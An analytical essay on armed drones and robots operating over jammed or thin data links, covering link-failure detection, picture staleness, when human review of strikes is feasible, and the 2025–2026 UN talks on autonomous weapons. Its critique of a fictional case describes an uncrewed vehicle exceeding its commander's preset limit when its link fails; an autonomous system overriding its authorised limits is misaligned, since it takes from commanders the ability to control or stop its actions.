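Just Security describes weapons that can continue an attack after losing their data link. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, an attack drone, could still pursue a selected target, and their operators gave up control only for the final dive. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens. Each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal and detonate by itself. Its software could also identify and prioritise targets, so the operators may have left some of the selection to the machine.

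The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards whether a person or the machine chose a target. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that people carry out its strike missions. The lack of a connection doesn't by itself show who chose the target, because a drone can fly without a link while finishing an approved attack or while choosing its own target.

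A CSIS study from March 2025 put the hit rate of drones with autonomous guidance in Ukraine at about 70 to 80%, compared with 10 to 20% without it. CSIS argues for more autonomy and takes donations from arms manufacturers, and companies that sell guidance modules benefit from high figures. A hit rate of 70% requires at least 70% of the drones to get close enough to lock on. This is possible on a well-planned mission but unlikely where many drones are shot down or lose their link before the guidance takes over in the last few hundred metres. The hit rate also doesn't show how often the pilot had marked the right object.

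Final-approach guidance was probably common by late 2026, but it had not replaced the data link for the rest of the flight, since pilots in the Crimean Bridge attack still steered by live video. It is uncertain how many drones had this guidance, or how many could choose a new target after losing contact.

### Knowing that the link has failed

A frozen video of a parked vehicle looks just like a live one. Suppose the link fails 20 seconds into the review window. Fifteen seconds later the supervisor, still looking at the last frame, recognises the lorry and presses stop. If her screen shows only that the command has gone out, she may turn to another robot, believing she has saved the driver. The screen should therefore show separately whether her station has sent the command, whether the drone has received it, and whether the drone has carried it out.

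If the operator knows that the link is down, she may still be able to warn friendly troops to leave the area, ask another aircraft to look, or try a second radio. She also needs to know what the drone does by default when the link fails, because a drone on its way home is no danger to the lorry. In its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense partly addresses this by suggesting that interfaces clearly indicate which actions the system will perform. The directive does not require a display of the link's condition or the age of the picture.

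The two ends of the link can detect a failure by exchanging short signals at fixed intervals. Sending one signal a second, each the size of the 464-bit stop command, takes less than 0.5 kb/s in each direction. The drone treats the link as lost when several signals in a row fail to arrive.

Allowing more missed signals reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real failure. Suppose interference destroys one signal in five at random. If the drone treats the link as lost after two misses in a row, there is an 87% chance of a false alarm during a one-minute attack run. If it waits for five misses, the chance falls to about 1.4%, but a real failure goes unnoticed for about five seconds. A drone at 90 km/h covers 125 metres in that time, so under a veto rule it could strike before it switches to a safer default. Real interference often comes in bursts, which would cause more false alarms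 than calculated here.

The supervisor also needs to see how old the picture is, counted from the moment the camera took it. If the count started on arrival, a picture that took four minutes to come over a 10 kb/s link would appear new. Software on her side can keep counting after the link fails and draw a ring around the target to show how far a person could have walked since the picture was taken.

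The drone can also break off an attack when the newest picture on the operator's screen is too old, for example more than ten seconds old. To do this, it needs her station to include that picture's number in each signal. This would prevent a strike when her commands still get through but her video has stopped. The check would not show whether she is looking at the screen.

When the link comes back, the drone should first report what it did while the link was down, including any weapons it used. That report fits into a few hundred bits, and the supervisor needs it before the stored pictures because the drone may be about to attack again.

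## Whether thin links force robots to act without review

When the link comes back, the supervisor can learn what the drone attacked, but she can no longer stop it. The argument that armed forces will have to accept this runs as follows:

1. Against a capable enemy, links will often be thin, late or absent.
2. Review needs more data, sooner, than such links can carry.
3. The robots' tasks cannot be delayed or given up.
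4. Therefore, robots must act without review.

Not all the people who supply the premises accept the conclusion. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, supplied the first premise in 2018, when he told Atherton that congestion and "active and probably effective interference" would make it an enormous challenge to send data back from the battlefield. He concluded from this only that teleoperation would be difficult.

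Ted Maciuba, the Army official who described AISUM, comes closest to the second. In 2022 he told Breaking Defense that limited bandwidth would leave soldiers "hard pressed" to control several robots at once. But his remedy was to send the soldiers thumbnails, so he still expected a person to look at what the robots had found.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) accept a version of the third premise. They write that armed forces need to decide faster than their enemies and that direct human control wastes the speed of AI. They also come closest to accepting the conclusion, although they want to move human judgement to an earlier stage rather than remove it.

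Kott was talking about steering a robot from a distance. Using the word "act" for both steering and killing can hide a gap in the argument, because a robot that steers itself without review is very different from one that kills without review.

### Protected, short and intermittent links

Kott's prediction fits the war in Ukraine well, at least for long radio links. Atherton calls remotely piloted aircraft "an anomaly of open skies", because American drones flew for years where nobody shot at or jammed them. But some links survive jamming, and others need to work only briefly.

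Fibre is the clearest exception, since jammers cannot affect it, but the cable is too short for deep strikes.

Shortening the radio link also helps. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, expected armed forces to keep people forward on the battlefield, particularly to command robots when long-range communications are degraded. In the earlier jamming example, the drone was 40 km from its supervisor and 4 km from a jammer, and the noise it received was 100 times as strong as her commands. If she moves to within 4 km of the drone, her commands arrive as strong as the noise, and the limit of a 1 MHz channel rises from about 14 kb/s to 1 Mb/s. A force can choose to move its supervisors forward like this, but they would be in much more danger, and a force that bought robots to keep its people away from the front may not want to accept that risk.

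An intermittent link may be enough for human review, because review needs a connection only from the request to the decision. Suppose the link has a 30% chance of working in any given minute, independent of the other minutes. A drone that must strike within a minute then has a 30% chance of reaching its supervisor, while one that can wait ten minutes has a chance of about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Gaps caused by hills or other traffic may behave roughly like this, but a jammer beside the target can stay on all day. In that case, the drone could film the launcher, fly 10 km back toward its supervisor, send the pictures and wait for an answer. In the same example, flying back reduces the noise from 100 times the strength of her commands to about 5 times. The round trip takes just over 13 minutes at 90 km/h.

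A parked launcher may still be there when the drone returns, but the approval will be almost seven minutes old, long enough for anyone who was within 600 metres to have walked up to the vehicle. A launcher that drove off at 54 km/h when the drone turned back could be 12 km away by then.

### What a snapshot can support

Scharre estimates that CODE could send a snapshot about every other second over a 50 kb/s link. That is fast enough for a one-minute review window, which counts directly against the second premise.

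However, a snapshot may support only a nominal check, in which the supervisor looks at the picture and answers, but her answer doesn't depend on whether the attack is right. Atherton expected low-resolution pictures that might be enough for people to "keep track of what the drones are doing", but judging a strike requires much more than that.

The earlier detector example shows the difference. The drone reports 18 launchers and 10 harmless objects, and attacks whatever the supervisor does not stop:

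| Review | Launchers attacked | Harmless objects attacked | Harmless share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| Poor picture: she stops half of each | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Clear picture: she stops 10% of launchers and 90% of harmless objects | 16.2 | 1 | 6% |

With the poor picture, she stops 14 attacks out of 28. Her choices are no better than chance, though an armed force that only counted her vetoes would think her review was strict. A better measure is how much more often she stops wrong attacks than right ones. The difference is zero with the poor picture and 80 percentage points with the clear one. A force can measure this in exercises by mixing false targets with real ones and sending the pictures over a link as slow as the one it expects in war.

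How well an operator can review a decision over a thin link will depend on what she has to judge. A sharp cropped image of a vehicle in the open is easy to send over a 50 kb/s link and can be good evidence. A few small stills are much weaker evidence of whether a man is holding a spade or a rifle, or whether he is trying to surrender.

In some cases, a person could not judge an attack even with all the data the sensors produce. For example, a drone's camera cannot show from above that a driver is asleep in the cab, even over a perfect link. In such cases, a thin link does not justify letting the robot judge the attack from the same data.

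The second premise is therefore too broad. A force with a 50 kb/s link could review many attacks on vehicles and forgo attacks on individual people, unless its tasks made attacks on people unavoidable.

### Which tasks can wait

A fixed target such as a bunker or a bridge will usually still be there tomorrow. Analysts can study it for days before launch, and the drone can come back if the link fails. Delay uses more fuel and may lead to the loss of the drone, but it rarely makes the task impossible. However, people cross bridges, so the supervisor still needs a recent picture before the strike.

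**Moving targets.** A rocket launcher can fire and leave within minutes, so the third premise is much more plausible here. Still, "cannot be given up" is a judgement about which loss is worse. Let *p* be the share of reported objects that are real targets, *V* the value of destroying one, and *H* the harm of hitting something harmless. On a simple weighing of gains and losses, an attack without review is worthwhile only if

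*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

In the detector example, 18 of 28 reports are real, so *H* has to be less than 1.8 times *V*. A commander who thinks killing a lorry driver is twice as bad as letting a launcher escape should hold fire. If 99 reports in 100 were real, the limit would rise from 1.8 to 99. The case for striking without review thus depends heavily on the detector's accuracy, which the state of the link does not change. The law of war also restricts the choice by requiring attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and take precautions, however valuable the target is.

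**Self-defence.** The third premise is most convincing when a weapon is about to hit. If a robot detects an attack drone 200 metres away, flying at 90 km/h, the drone arrives in eight seconds, which is less than the ten seconds a judgement takes in the earlier examples. A person sitting beside the gun would also be too slow, so it is the short warning that prevents review, not the thin link.

The case for letting a robot fire without review also depends on what it is defending and what it shoots at. An army can accept losing a supply robot but not a crew. Shooting down an incoming drone usually kills nobody, whereas a robot that fires at people who approach it may kill a farmer or a surrendering soldier. An armed force could allow robots to shoot down drones without review but forbid them to fire at people without it.

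Electronic warfare, like self-defence, happens fast. Bob Work, a former senior Pentagon official, told Atherton that people could not keep up with systems that constantly scan the radio spectrum and jam whatever they can. He may well be right, but changing frequency or jamming a radio without human approval is different from deciding to kill someone.

A reconnaissance drone without a link can store its pictures and bring them back. The pictures lose value during the delay, especially if the enemy is moving, but the drone only flies and films while it is out of contact.

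Some supply deliveries cannot wait, and neither can the evacuation of a wounded soldier. A robot that loses its link on such a trip should probably keep driving. It needs reliable obstacle avoidance so that it doesn't hit anyone on the road, but it doesn't need permission to attack. Even if the four-step argument holds for supply and reconnaissance, it doesn't support unreviewed attacks.

### Does more autonomy mean less communication?

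Maciuba said, "The more autonomy you have, the less communications you need." He reasoned that robots that process data on board send less of it back, and robots that steer themselves do not need somebody to direct every movement.

A rough calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a teleoperated ground robot sends 3 Mb/s of driving video all the time. If it drives itself 88% of the time, as the Army's test vehicles did, and sends video only for the rest, the average falls to 360 kb/s. Suppose it also sends a review request with a 100 kb still every two minutes:

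| Change | Average data saved |
|---|---|
| The robot drives itself 88% of the time | 2,640 kb/s |
| It stops sending review requests with small stills | 0.8 kb/s |
| It stops sending review requests with high-definition pictures | 21 kb/s |

Letting the robot drive itself saves more than 3,000 times as much data as letting it attack without sending small stills for a person to review. Even if the stills are high-definition, it saves more than 100 times as much. An army that only wants to save bandwidth can get nearly all of the savings by letting robots drive themselves, and still have a person judge whether to use force.

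Averages do not show whether a review request can get through at the moment it is needed, often when the robot is close to the target, where jamming is worst. A robot that selects its own targets no longer depends on the link at that moment. This is a real military advantage, but it comes from not needing a reply, and Maciuba's point about bandwidth does not show that the advantage is worth the extra mistakes.

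Total traffic may not fall. Ten robots that each average 360 kb/s need 3.6 Mb/s, more than one teleoperated robot needs. Maciuba expected the Army to carry voice and other data on the spectrum it saved. Hepworth and colleagues favour much more autonomy but still list "communication, communication, and communication" as a requirement, because the commander has to explain her purpose and the robot has to confirm it and propose a plan. Much of this exchange can happen over a short-range link or a cable before the robot leaves.

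Atherton writes that low bandwidth "encourages autonomy" and moves people from piloting robots to supervising them. Removing the supervisor's say over attacks requires a further decision.

### Judgement before launch

A person who cannot review an attack during the mission can still decide beforehand what the robot may do. The limits on target, area and time in the previous section are one way to do this. Hepworth and colleagues propose a broader arrangement, which they call meaningful human command.

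They contrast meaningful human command with meaningful human control, which they define as a relationship where an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that an enemy can attack this relationship by jamming the link, and that it makes little sense to build autonomous machines and then keep them waiting for people. Their model is mission command, a leadership style that originated in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and her subordinates decide how to achieve that result. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who had in mind something like the advance directives patients use to set out their wishes for medical care.

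Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. Aircraft cannot reach a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends him to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

At first the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2 to 3%, so it carries on and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but the message does not get through because the vehicle is in a dead zone. It takes the detour at once. When the vehicle is partway round, the commander receives the notification and replies, "Detour approved".

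The paper presents this as a success, and for an evacuation it probably is. Waiting could have killed the soldier, and the commander could still have ordered the vehicle back. But the vehicle exceeded its limit because the link had failed. If an armed drone was ordered not to strike within 100 metres of a house, and it relaxed that limit to 70 metres for the same reason and struck, the commander's later reply could not undo the strike. For attacks, the limits set before launch have to hold even when breaking them seems to serve the mission.

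The story is also weak evidence that machines can work under mission command. Hepworth and colleagues use it to change an earlier study's answer on whether machines can follow a commander's intent from "yes and no" to "yes". But the vehicle in the story understands its commander perfectly because they wrote it that way, and they did not test a real vehicle.

Commanders have always sent soldiers beyond the reach of new orders. But a soldier who arrives at a bridge and finds children on it can recognise that their orders no longer fit, even if nobody mentioned children. A robot can do this only if its software detects the children and treats them as a reason to stop.

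Circumstances can also change in ways that no camera shows. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus looks the same throughout. Suppose soldiers use such a bus for two hours on average, and the use is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that it is civilian again *t* hours after approval is then

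*P* = 1 − exp(−*t*/2),

which is 15% after 20 minutes and 78% after three hours. A tank stays a military vehicle, so an approval to attack it lasts longer, though its crew may surrender or civilians may gather around it.

A thin link still helps here because a stop command takes only a few hundred bits. If another unit reports that the soldiers have left the bus, the supervisor can cancel the attack even if the drone has sent her no pictures. A force that gives up on review because its link is poor should therefore keep the ability to recall its robots.

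### The ability to intervene in the UN talks

Governments have debated these issues for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked in 2025 whether this meant that people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target.

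GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, accepts that a good deal of control can be exercised in advance, through limits that states set on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. On intervention, it calls for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner and/or" that have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a drone that switches itself off after 30 minutes would satisfy this clause even if jamming prevented anyone from reaching it during that time. The timer would limit how many mistakes the drone could make, but would not allow anyone to stop a particular one.

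The draft also says a weapon must not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. An armed robot that, like the evacuation vehicle, relaxed its own limits could break that rule. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep this safeguard and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

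In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair presents another revision of the paragraph on human judgement and control as a compromise between all sides. The group then adopted its final report by consensus, so the December draft shows what states were discussing rather than the exact terms they accepted.

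According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that normally waits for approval but can attack without it would therefore probably count. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the weapon "is intended to" engage.

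At the same meeting, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its reading, one of the measures in the paragraph on human judgement and control allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. It also said "control" does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Navigation is fairly uncontroversial, but "self-protection" could mean anything from evading a missile to firing at people.

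In another United Nations transcript, a different delegation argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon does something wrong. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment. Tracing that chain may identify someone to hold responsible after a strike, but it does not give anyone the means to prevent the strike.

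The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to keep the draft's measures on human control and add two rules. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters.

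Together, the two rules would exclude many of the attacks that are hardest to review over a thin link. The bus would be off limits even while it carried soldiers. But the rules would not correct a detector that mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, or ensure that nobody is standing next to a real launcher.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This warning applies much more to a drone that has five hours to search a road than to one that has ten minutes to find a particular column of tanks.

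The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported negotiations.

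Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) also names these three as the main obstacles. It quotes the Red Cross as saying that people must keep control over the use of force and never leave life-and-death decisions to machines.

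Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Few armed forces have more experience of jammed links, so its position is weak evidence that heavy jamming does not make a country reject limits on autonomous weapons. The evidence is weak because nobody had settled what the protocol would require, and a rule that accepted a timer instead of a live link would restrict Ukraine much less.

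The expert group has until 2028 to settle whether a weapon needs a working link to its supervisor or only a timer. The general law of war applies to these weapons, but until then each armed force decides how its supervisors must be able to intervene.
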